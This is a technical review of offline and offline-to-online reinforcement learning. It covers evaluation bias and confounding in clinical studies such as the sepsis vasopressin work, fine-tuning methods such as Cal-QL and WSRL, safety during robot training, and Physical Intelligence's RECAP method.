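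In the earlier log of 900, 90 and 1 trips on routes A, B and C, B has a higher mean reward than A. With a minimum count of 50, SPIBB keeps C at its old share of 0.1% and moves the rest to B. With a minimum of 100, it also keeps B at its old share of 9.1%, so the policy doesn't change. A pessimistic learner would drop C, whereas SPIBB goes on using it as rarely as the couriers did. This may suit a hospital, where physicians sometimes have good reasons for an unusual treatment. SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the old one by no more than a margin. That margin shrinks as the minimum count rises, but a high minimum also rules out most improvements.

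### Choosing hyperparameters without trying the policies

Every offline method has settings, such as α in CQL or the minimum count in SPIBB. A hospital can't choose them by trying out the resulting policies, so it has to rank the policies by estimates from its records. The highest estimate is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable, as with the maximum in the Bellman backup. Re-evaluating the chosen policy on fresh held-out data corrects for this selection bias, but not for an error that the evaluation method makes every time.

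Ranking policies by the Q-values from their own training takes the least computation. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found that these Q-values gave estimates of improvement 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, over about 450 training runs on stroke records. Rhee also cites a 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens, in which the true ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from fitted Q-evaluation and below 0.3 with the ranking from the policies' own Q-values. But fitted Q-evaluation requires choosing a network size, learning rate and number of rounds, and making those choices requires a way to judge evaluations.

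Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, write that the field has no standard procedure. The best setting can depend on how the records are divided into training and validation sets, so they split their data at random ten times, chose the settings that did best across all ten splits, and retrained on all the data. This reduces the influence of a lucky split but cannot remove a bias that all ten splits share.

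### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became the standard medical test case after Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician" in 2018. Their policy chose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to reduce deaths within 90 days. They divided the patient records into four-hour steps, up to 18 per patient, with 25 possible dose combinations at each step. They concluded that the policy's choices were, on average, better than the physicians'.

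That conclusion came from weighted importance sampling on past patients. A full-length record could contain any of 25¹⁸, or about 10²⁵, dose sequences, so few patients can have received doses close to those the policy would have given. Rhee notes that the paper did not confirm its estimate with fitted Q-evaluation or a comparable method, and did not check whether the reward partly reflected how ill patients were initially.

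The second problem is confounding, where something influences both the treatment and the outcome, and a larger dataset wouldn't solve it. Suppose a drug has no effect, and physicians give it to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones. If 40% of the severely ill and 10% of the mildly ill die, mortality is 34% with the drug and 16% without it. If the records don't include severity, the drug will appear to more than double the risk of death. Pessimism doesn't help, because both actions are common in the data. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates all assume that the recorded state includes every such factor.

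### A check for comparable patients

In a randomised trial, the groups that receive different treatments have similar ages and blood pressures on average. Medical statisticians try to achieve the same in hospital records by weighting each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability that they would receive the treatment they got. They then check covariate balance, meaning whether the weighted groups are similar in their recorded characteristics. The comparison is suspect if they are not, and even balanced groups may differ in something nobody recorded.

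Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the sepsis data and task definition that many studies have used since the AI Clinician. On held-out patients, weighting improved the balance for only the first two time steps, or the first four when they reduced the decision to a choice among five doses of fluid. At later steps, hardly any patients had received the same sequence of doses, and some variances were too large for the computer to represent.

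Spear and colleagues show that two common remedies, capping the weights and dividing by their sum, only appeared to restore balance over the whole stay. At long horizons, both make the weights nearly equal, which amounts to not weighting at all. Weighted importance sampling also divides by the sum of the weights, so a stable-looking estimate of a long treatment policy is suspect for the same reason.

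They tested one dataset with their own propensity models rather than testing each published policy. They also leave open whether the sepsis studies are biased or the check itself fails over so many steps. In either case, the records don't establish that patients on different treatment paths were comparable beyond the first few hours.

### When to start vasopressin

The best-known recent study involves a much simpler decision, whether to start vasopressin. Patients in septic shock normally receive norepinephrine first, and physicians disagree about when to add vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to make this decision each hour, using data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The study evaluated the policy on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere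 in the United States.

In the outside hospitals, the policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it from physicians. It would also have started vasopressin while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's reward to be 31 points higher than the physicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). A separate analysis, adjusted for the patients' recorded condition, found lower odds of death when physicians' decisions matched the policy's, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91).

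Several of the study's own checks weakened the result. For the 628 Californian patients, the interval for the reward difference ran from −48 to 129. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, and the results also lost significance with two-hour steps or equal weights for the parts of the reward. Even when both the policy and the physicians would have given a patient the drug, the hour matched only 14% of the time.

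Kalimouttou and colleagues also reported an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the association away. For a risk ratio R above 1, the formula is

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, statisticians approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, √0.81 = 0.9, and invert it to get R = 1.11. Putting R into the formula gives the published value of 1.46. A factor that raised both the chance of following the policy and the risk of death by 46% could therefore account for the whole result. The upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

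The data lacked two candidates for such a factor, timely antibiotics and control of the source of infection, as Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC'S of AI*. They also object to the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison, such as starting vasopressin above a very high dose of norepinephrine, because guidelines already favour starting earlier. A better simple rule might have done as well as the learned one.

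OVISS found a larger benefit than earlier evidence would suggest. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. These trials don't contradict the OVISS figure of roughly 0.9, because it is within that interval and the trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, not when. But they do make a large effect less likely.

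The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a critical-care website, focuses on the learning method. The study used fitted Q-iteration, which does not penalize actions absent from the data. Weighted importance sampling also gives most weight to patients whose physicians happened to agree with the policy, and these may be simpler cases.

The reward also had odd consequences. It gave 1 point for each hour of survival and subtracted 20 for death, so these two terms gave the same total for a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours as for one who died there after 44. The Bottom Line still supports testing a learned policy at the bedside, with a person checking its decisions, but prefers one trained by newer offline methods.

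### A policy that mostly defers to physicians

Lee and colleagues designed their method, PROP-RL, to avoid large departures from clinical practice. They used data from 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine to learn when to give loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, to patients with breathing difficulties. They grouped patients' conditions into 60 states and trained the policy with a batch constraint and a penalty for uncertainty. In states where the choice made little difference to the estimated outcome, the policy left the decision to the physician.

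It did so in 36 states. In 22 others it recommended what most physicians already did, and it clearly went against them in only the remaining two. For stays that included those two states, weighted importance sampling on records from a later year estimated that the policy would reduce mortality by 1.6 percentage points (0.4 to 2.7), from 3.8% to 2.2%. Deferring makes such an estimate more stable, because the importance ratio is exactly 1 wherever the policy copies the physicians. It also means a trial could focus on a specific question about two kinds of patient. The estimate could still be wrong if physicians treated those patients differently for reasons missing from the records.

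In one check, Lee and colleagues estimated a mortality of 6.2% under the physicians' own policy in the later year, which matched the actual figure. This check would be worth making in every study, because the physicians' policy is the only one whose value can be measured directly from the records, and an evaluation method should at least get that value right.

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) appears to fail this check. It describes a CQL policy trained to choose daily steroid doses. The only estimate of the policy's value came from fitted Q-evaluation, which gave 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for physicians. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, plus at most 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. Mortality was 38.6%, so survival and death contribute about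 0.23 on average, and seven days of maximum bonuses would add 1.05. The physicians' average should therefore be below about 1.3. Either the evaluation was inaccurate or it used different rewards from the published ones. In both cases, the 0.10 difference is weak evidence that the policy is better than physicians.

The policy recommended steroids less often than physicians did. But Zhang and colleagues had excluded every patient with no record of steroid treatment, so their data couldn't show how patients fare without steroids.

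### Rewards that measure how ill patients were

Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee trained policies on 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals to choose among six options for preventing further clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Importance sampling was unusable because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients. Under fitted Q-evaluation, a CQL policy scored 0.0069 higher than the physicians (p = 0.048), and 0.0101 higher when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration (p = 0.0002).

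Disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict each patient's disability from data that excluded treatments, and based the reward on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. After a similar correction for early deterioration, the lead fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). When the reward used disability after one year, the same approach reduced the lead from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

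Subtracting such a prediction changes every policy's value by the same amount, because all the policies start with the same patients. An exact evaluation would find the same difference between two fixed policies with or without the subtraction. The fall therefore suggests that the original lead came from incomplete adjustment for severity, although CQL may also have learned a different policy from each reward. The one-year comparison is cleaner, because the uncorrected three-month reward also contained separate terms for death and good recovery, which the corrected version left out.

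The correction may have removed some real treatment benefit, but Rhee puts this at no more than 27%, which would still leave a very small effect. Even the uncorrected lead of 0.0101 was only 6% of one point on the disability scale, the smallest difference that matters to patients. These hospitals followed guidelines closely, and 98.3% of the recorded features were the same at both decisions, so a sequential method had little to improve. The result doesn't rule out gains where practice varies more.

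The uncorrected result had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain it. Rhee points out that an E-value concerns factors missing from the data, but severity was in the data. Rhee derived the 18.37 from how much the results varied between training runs, so it isn't comparable with the 1.46 from OVISS.

### Trials with patients

Unlike the sepsis, diuretic and stroke studies, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* used its policy to treat patients. The system learned to adjust insulin doses by training on a model of patients, much as MOPO trains its policy in a learned simulator. In a trial with 16 hospital patients, average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe low blood sugar.

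The trial had no control group, so it doesn't show how much of the fall would have happened under ordinary hospital care. Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. If 17% of patients were prone to a severe episode, a group of 16 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

Another insulin policy, for patients recovering from heart surgery, was trained offline on data from 5,228 patients. According to *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, it had a higher estimated reward than clinicians at outside hospitals (−0.63 against −1.02), and senior clinicians' doses were no better than the policy's in a comparison of accuracy and safety. Both comparisons judged the doses it recommended, without measuring outcomes in patients who received them.

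Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their policy at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce it in clinical settings. A randomised trial would be exploration, since it would be run to learn how uncertain decisions affect patients, but physicians could monitor the results and overrule the policy. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

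*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The trial compares two strategies that add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches a fixed threshold, with one threshold four times the other. Hospitals switch between the two strategies, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the OVISS policy's preference for starting early, but it would not show that a learned rule, which varies the timing from patient to patient, does better than a fixed threshold.

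## Fine-tuning an offline policy through live interaction

Many engineers keep training an offline policy while it acts, which they call offline-to-online training or fine-tuning. In a randomised trial, by contrast, the policy normally stays fixed. Live interaction supplies data missing from the log, such as the results of unseen actions, and starting from an offline policy should be safer and require less live interaction than starting from a random one.

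However, performance often falls before it improves. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned policies from four offline methods on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a bowl. All four policies started at about half the maximum score. Three of them, including the one trained with IQL, improved slowly. The fourth was trained with CQL, which deliberately underestimates the values of unseen actions. This policy lost most of what it had learned offline and needed many live steps to regain it before improving further.

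### How low values mislead the learner

Suppose the offline policy takes the canal path, which has a true value of 10, but conservative training estimated it at 2. This did no harm offline because the estimates for the other routes were even lower, and the policy only needs to rank the routes correctly. When live training starts, the robot tries an alley and earns 5. Because 5 is higher than the estimate of 2 for the canal path, the robot switches to the alley. It then earns 5 points less per trip than it would on the canal path, until it has enough evidence to raise its estimate for that path.

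Nakamoto and colleagues saw this pattern in CQL's Q-values, which were far below the true values at the end of offline training. The Q-values rose sharply when live training began, and the policy's performance recovered over the same period. This timing alone doesn't prove that the low values caused the drop, but preventing the values from becoming so low would test that explanation.

### Cal-QL

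Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) stops pushing a value down once it falls below that of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. It changes one term in CQL's penalty:

penalty = α · (E[max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))] − E[Q(s, a) for logged a])

In the first term, a comes from the current policy, and V_ref(s) is the reference policy's value in state s. If Q(s, a) is below V_ref(s), the maximum is V_ref(s), so lowering Q(s, a) further does not reduce the penalty. The learner can estimate V_ref(s) by adding up the rewards that followed that state in the log. This estimate doesn't require the value of any unseen action, so it avoids extrapolation error.

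If the couriers earned 7 on average from this junction, Cal-QL records a value of about 7 or more for the offline policy. The robot then stays on the canal path because the alley's 5 no longer looks better. But if the alley returned 8 and the canal path's recorded value were 7, the learner would still switch, even though the canal path is worth 10. Cal-QL protects only against actions that are worse than the reference policy, which here is the couriers', so it helps little if they were poor drivers. With neural networks, it also can't guarantee that the values stay above the reference in every state.

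On eleven simulated tasks, Cal-QL raised the average score from 44 to 90 during fine-tuning, while CQL went from 42 to 71 and IQL from 50 to 69. The difference was greatest for a robotic hand turning a pen, where CQL fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Nakamoto and colleagues also measured regret, the average shortfall during fine-tuning, which is more informative than the final score for someone worried about poor performance during learning. On a scale where 1 is the worst, Cal-QL's regret was 0.22, compared with 0.41 for CQL and 0.38 for IQL.

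Cal-QL helped most when the data were narrow. In one maze, the log contained only trips between a fixed start and a fixed goal. CQL's score fell when live training began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not fall. With more varied data from the same maze, CQL's values were already above the reference, and the two methods behaved alike.

### What happens without the offline data

Cal-QL continues to train on the offline log, mixed with live data, which takes a lot of computation when the log is very large. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried discarding the log. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell nearly to zero and did not recover. Cal-QL's also fell, then returned to roughly its starting level but did not get much higher.

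They traced this to what they call a downward spiral. Suppose the robot's first live trip takes it down a familiar street to an unfamiliar square, to which pessimistic training assigned a value of −20. If the street has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9, the backup gives the street a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, even if its true value is 6. A street that leads into it then gets −1 + 0.9 × (−19) = −18.1. Training on logged trips would normally help keep the streets' values from falling like this, but the learner no longer uses those trips.

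Zhou and colleagues' method, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), begins with 5,000 live steps in which the offline policy acts but stays fixed. The data from these steps resemble the log, so their values are less pessimistic, but they come from states that the policy actually visits. The learner then trains only on live data, using a standard online algorithm with no pessimistic penalty. It has ten critics and updates them four times per live step.

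Without the warm-up, performance was worse or much more variable in three environments. Starting with random actions instead gave little benefit, so the learner doesn't simply need more data. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes led to unstable training, while 20,000 steps slowed later improvement on one kitchen task.

Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of live operation, including 11 minutes of warm-up, the policy succeeded in 20 of 20. The offline data for this task came from an earlier online training run, so a real robot had already explored to produce them.

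### Why some initial loss may be unavoidable

WSRL's performance still falls when training starts, although it recovers faster than the older methods do without the log. Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent the drop by training only the critic at first, for 10,000 or 30,000 steps, so that its values would be accurate before the policy changed. Performance still dropped once they unfroze the policy.

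They argue that no fine-tuning method that lacks the offline data can avoid an initial drop in performance in every environment and with every dataset. Suppose the robot crosses the canal on a plank barely wider than its wheels and earns its reward only on the other side. Steering one degree further puts it in the water. The learner has to change the policy to improve it, but it can't determine beforehand which small changes are harmless.

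This argument is an intuition supported by a citation to earlier theoretical work, not a full proof. It doesn't apply to a policy that never changes, which loses nothing through fine-tuning. A cautious learner might also lose very little if small changes in steering have only small effects. But the argument does rule out a general guarantee that fine-tuning will never make a policy worse.

### RLPD and policy expansion

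Reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD), which Ball and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the log without any offline training. It starts with a random policy and draws half of each training batch from the log and half from live experience. Zhou and colleagues found that it learned faster than Cal-QL in three simulated environments, which raises doubts about the value of offline training when a simulator is available and only learning speed matters. On a real robot, however, RLPD's first actions are random, so it gives up the safer start that offline training is meant to provide.

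RLPD is not always faster, either. In the peg-insertion experiment, a robot-learning system built on RLPD had the same log as WSRL but succeeded in none of its 20 attempts after 50 minutes of live training. It often reached positions outside the data and stopped there. Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL some of RLPD's network features and the same number of training updates per live step as RLPD. This version generally matched or beat RLPD's final performance and had lower regret.

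Policy expansion, which Zhang, Xu and Yu introduced in 2023, freezes the offline policy and adds a new one that learns from live data. At each step, both policies produce an action, and the system takes the one with the higher Q-value. This preserves the offline policy but does not guarantee that the robot will use it. If the critic assigns 2 to the offline policy's canal path and 5 to the new policy's alley, the robot will take the alley.

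A less drastic approach keeps the log but changes how often the learner uses each part of it. Song, Lee and Park (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, give more weight to trips that the current policy is likely to repeat. The weight is based on the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives to the logged actions. For a trip with two actions that have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is √0.36 = 0.6. For a trip with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the mean is 0.2, so with the simplest settings the learner samples steps from the first trip three times as often. They found that this consistently reduced the early drop on D4RL tasks.

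### Three regimes of fine-tuning

WSRL and RLPD each do better on some tasks. On one large maze WSRL was far ahead, while on a task in which a robotic hand moves a ball RLPD was. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simple explanation: a learner should hold on to whichever is better, the offline policy or the behaviour in the log. They measure how well it does so by

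stability = worst performance during fine-tuning − offline baseline

The offline baseline is the performance of the offline policy or the average return in the data, whichever is higher. Suppose the policy scores 60 and the average return in the data is 50, so the baseline is 60. If the policy falls to 35 during fine-tuning and then rises to 90, its stability, the worst performance minus the baseline, is 35 − 60 = −25. Its plasticity, the best performance minus the worst, is 90 − 35 = 55. The baseline, stability and plasticity always add up to the best performance, here 60 − 25 + 55 = 90.

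A stability score can be negative even when fine-tuning didn't make the policy worse. If the offline policy scores 40 and the logged data average 70, stability is −30 before live training begins. Fine-tuning may then need to recover good behaviour in the log that offline training failed to learn.

In the three regimes, the offline policy is clearly better than the data, about as good, or clearly worse. Methods that build on the policy, such as WSRL, should work better in the first regime, and methods that keep the data, such as RLPD, should work better in the third. Li and colleagues tested this in 63 settings, combining 21 datasets with three ways of training offline.

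| Offline policy compared with the data | Settings | As predicted | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | – |
| Worse | 23 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 45 | 3 |

In the other 15 settings, the result was one category away from the prediction, such as a tie where one group was expected to win. The rule is therefore a useful guide to choosing a method, but it doesn't predict how far performance will fall.

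Using the rule also requires knowing how well the offline policy performs, which normally means running it before any fine-tuning and taking the risks of a first deployment. Li and colleagues tried to identify the regime from learned Q-values instead, but their predictions were right in only 51% of settings and opposite in 30%.

The method that improves a policy most may not be the one with the smallest early drop in performance. When the offline policy was better than the data, keeping the offline method's penalty limited this drop but also held back improvement, and it did better than a warm-up in only 5 of 32 settings. When the policy was worse than the data, resetting its network to random values often helped in the long run, although it destroyed the initial performance. Someone fine-tuning a robot among pedestrians may reasonably accept slower learning to limit the early drop.

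### How often performance falls, and for how long

Su, Luo and Zhang (December 2025) reported in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* that fine-tuning often left policies worse than before. They trained three walking robots online, used the recorded experience for offline training with IQL, then fine-tuned the policies with the same algorithm. They prepared the data in two ways, which gave six comparisons, and the average score fell in five of them, even after 400,000 to 450,000 live steps. For the four-legged robot, it fell from 92.5 to 63.5 with one kind of data and to 85.1 with the other.

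These policies might have improved with more fine-tuning. When Su and colleagues extended it to a million steps for the hopping robot, performance recovered and eventually exceeded its starting level. The comparison also somewhat favours the starting policies, because each was the best of several versions tested live, while the fine-tuned policy was the last version.

The same experiments tested the other remedies. Policy expansion lowered the average score in all nine environments outside the simulated kitchen. Cal-QL improved many policies, but on one kitchen task its score fell from 114.8 to 41.2 with one kind of data and from 141.7 to 25.3 with the other. When the rewards gave continuing credit for completed steps, the score fell less with the first kind of data and rose slightly with the second. The size of the drop can therefore depend on the data and rewards as well as the algorithm.

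*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) measured recovery times for a newer method, HiP3, which trains policies in a learned simulator, some more pessimistic than others, and switches between five of them during fine-tuning. All 24 runs with simulated running and hopping robots recovered their initial performance within 38,000 live steps. The median was 12,000 steps, and 18 runs recovered within 20,000.

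How long these steps take depends on how often the task requires a decision. A robot that makes ten decisions a second completes 12,000 steps in 20 minutes, while a medical policy that makes one decision an hour would need 500 patient-days. The recovery times are also specific to HiP3. On the original tasks, its average drop was 7.9 points, compared with 3.4 for Cal-QL. When the gravity, friction, noise and rewards differed from those in the offline data, the average drops were 12.7 points for HiP3 and 13.4 for Cal-QL.

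HiP3 also runs each policy in its collection once before fine-tuning, for up to 500 live steps, to choose the five candidates. With 100 policies, this could take 50,000 steps, which the fine-tuning budget does not include. Ranking the policies by fitted Q-evaluation avoids these trials, and on four altered tasks it reduced the average final score only from 82.1 to 78.4.

### Lost score and physical harm

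A robot's performance can fall without causing an accident. If it waits at the depot, it scores badly but harms nobody. A robot that learns to take the canal bank at full speed may score better on average even if it occasionally falls in, so a method with low regret is not necessarily safe. Safety has to be measured by counting failures, unless the reward already gives them enough weight.

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) count failures that require a person to step in, such as a robot breaking something or knocking an object out of reach. Their method trains three components offline: a policy for the task, a recovery policy that moves the robot away from danger, and a learned simulator that predicts failures. Only the task policy changes during live training.

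Before each action, the simulator predicts what would happen over the next few steps if the task policy continued. It then adds up the predicted failures, giving less weight to later ones:

risk = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴc_H

Here c₀ is the predicted chance of failure at the current step, c₁ at the next, and so on up to H steps ahead. If the chances for three steps are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and γ is 0.9, the risk is 0.09 + 0.243 = 0.333. This exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so the recovery policy would choose the action instead of the task policy. The task policy learns from the resulting transition whichever policy chose the action.

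In four simulated tasks, this reduced the number of episodes with failures by an average of 43.6% compared with the same fine-tuning without protection. The protected robot still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes, depending on the task, over one million training steps. That many failures would be acceptable in a simulator but not with patients.

Both the failure predictor and the recovery policy reduced failures. On the task with the fewest failures, in which the robot kicks a ball into a goal, replacing the simulator's forecast with a simpler network that estimates long-term risk increased failure episodes to 1,687. Using the simulator to plan safe actions, instead of a trained recovery policy, increased them to 2,023.

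### Results on a real robot

Li and colleagues then tested their method on a real robot arm with three tasks: pushing an object around a wall, pushing one past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. Over 50 training episodes per task, the method reduced failures by an average of 73.1%. This figure is based on failed steps rather than failed episodes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 43.6% in simulation.

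They also report an 11.3% improvement in performance. This figure matches the average increase in the protected policies' scores during fine-tuning, not an advantage over unprotected training. By the same calculation, the unprotected policies improved by 15.0%, though from lower starting scores. The protected policies finished ahead on two of the three tasks. The results suggest that a robot can avoid many failures and still improve, but not that protection makes it learn faster.

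The method also needs examples of failure. For the simulations, the researchers added noise to the offline policy's actions and recorded the accidents. For the real robot, people steered it into failures by remote control, which took about 10 to 20 minutes per task. This moves some of the risk from live training to data collection, where a person can control it and use objects that are cheap to replace. In the wall task, for example, the object was only assumed to be fragile. Failures can't be collected this way for drug dosing, because that would mean deliberately giving patients dangerous doses.

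The predictor and recovery policy stay fixed, so they may become less reliable if the task policy changes and takes the robot to places where neither has enough data. Li and colleagues prove that replacing risky actions helps learning, but they assume that the recovery policy is nearly always safe and that safe actions are better for the task on average. The second assumption fails if the fastest route runs along the edge of the canal and the reward counts only speed.

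Three standard methods for limiting costs during online training performed far worse than the failure-aware method on a task in which the robot pushes a puck without letting it leave the workspace. Starting from the same offline policy, the three earned average returns between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for the failure-aware method.

### Keeping the offline policy as a fallback

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during early fine-tuning, or delaying aggressive updates. An engineer could, for example, restore the offline policy whenever the new one's success rate falls too far. This would limit how long a bad policy stays in use, but the engineer first has to detect the drop.

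By Hoeffding's inequality, 21 trips are enough to estimate a success rate to within 30 percentage points with 95% confidence, but estimating it to within 5 points takes 738. A collapse in the success rate would soon be obvious, but a small decline could go unnoticed for a long time. Rare accidents are even harder to detect. A policy that causes an accident on an average of one trip in a thousand has about a 48% chance of completing 738 trips without one.

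Switching back to the offline policy also can't prevent a fall if the new policy has already brought the robot too close to the canal to stop. This is why the failure-aware method checks each action in advance instead of waiting for the score to drop. Even when the offline policy takes over in time, the robot may be in a state that the policy's training data never covered.

Jump-start reinforcement learning lets the offline policy control the first part of each episode before the new policy takes over. This limits how long the new policy acts, but the dangerous part of an episode may come at the end. An engineer could instead run the offline policy for the whole episode and only record the actions the new policy would have taken. That would add no exploration risk, but it also wouldn't show what happens when the robot takes those actions.

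## Robots trained in repeated rounds of deployment and offline learning

Some robotics groups alternate between deployment and offline learning instead of fine-tuning a policy while it acts. They deploy a fixed policy, record what happens, retrain offline on everything recorded so far, and deploy the result. As in live training, this provides data on the results of the policy's own actions, but no untested change reaches the robot in the middle of a task.

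In 2020, Matsushima and colleagues proposed a measure for such methods called deployment efficiency, which counts the different policies a learner uses to collect data. The older measure, sample efficiency, counts the steps it takes. A robot that updates its policy after each of a million steps uses a million policies, while one that works for 100,000 steps with each of ten fixed policies takes as many steps but uses only ten. The researchers sought to limit deployments because each new policy brings new risks.

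### How RECAP labels actions

RECAP, a method that the company Physical Intelligence published in November 2025, trains robots in rounds of deployment and offline learning. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. They first trained the model offline on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then improved it on individual tasks, such as making espresso, in one or more rounds.

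In each round, the robot attempts the task several hundred times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an operator takes over by remote control to correct mistakes. RECAP then trains a value function V to predict the total reward still to come. Every step has a reward of −1 and a failure adds a large penalty, so in an attempt that is going well, V is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is

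advantage = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(state 50 steps later) − V(current state)

Suppose V is −500 now and −430 fifty steps later. The advantage is −50 − 430 + 500 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the value function's prediction.

RECAP labels each action positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold, which is usually set so that about 40% of the new data is positive. Human corrections are always labeled positive. The policy trains on all the data with the label as an extra input, and it always receives the positive label when it acts. Decision Transformer works similarly, but its users often request a return higher than any in the log. RECAP's positive label only specifies an action that is better than usual for the current state, and the log contains examples of such actions.

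The value function V averages the outcomes of logged attempts, so RECAP never has to estimate the value of an unseen action. It can still credit an action for a lucky outcome, because the advantage depends on what followed the action in a single attempt. The value function also needs examples of failure, which successful demonstrations don't provide. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined RECAP with a different value function and trained that function on failed attempts as well, partly to prevent overly optimistic estimates.

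### What the rounds achieved

The table compares the final policies with the same model after offline training and demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Attempts added | Throughput | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Up 50% | Success above 90% after one round |
| Varied laundry | 450 without corrections, 287 with | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved |
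| Espresso | 414 without corrections, 429 with, in one round | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with, in each of two rounds | Fell, then doubled | About 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Most failures with the boxes happened because the robot ran out of time, so these failure rates don't measure how often accidents happened. However, an espresso attempt also failed if the robot spilled the coffee.

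The gains depended on how RECAP used the data. Amin and colleagues used two other methods, including advantage-weighted imitation, to train policies on the same T-shirt data, and both struggled to improve on the starting policy. The gains also depended on the amount of data, since throughput in box assembly rose only after a second round. After each round, the researchers retrained from the original offline model instead of the latest policy, because this helped keep the policy from drifting over several rounds.

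On the T-shirts, the robot improved without any corrections, but its starting policy was already good. On harder tasks, people corrected large mistakes, and the robot's own attempts helped it refine details such as speed. Amin and colleagues describe the exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robot finds new solutions only through the randomness in its policy or when a person intervenes. People therefore did part of the exploring, and they also labelled the attempts and reset the scene.

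### RECAP as a baseline in a 96-robot study

Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, compared RECAP with their own method on five tasks. They changed RECAP considerably, using only one round, a separate value network for each task, and a starting policy without RECAP's offline pretraining. That policy had learned from demonstrations and then from corrections people made while it acted. The table gives success rates in per cent over 120 attempts per task, on two robots that had supplied no training data.

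| Task | Starting policy | RECAP | Fleet method | Robots used by fleet method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | 95.0 | 99.2 | 16 |
| Folding clothes | 85.8 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 16 |
| Charging a phone | 60.0 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 16 |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 32 |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2 | 75.0 | 98.3 | 96 |

RECAP raised the average from 81.0 to 85.8 but did worse than the starting policy on two tasks. With 120 attempts per task, only its gain on phone charging is clearly larger than chance would produce. These results are weak evidence of how RECAP would perform with its usual pretraining and more rounds.

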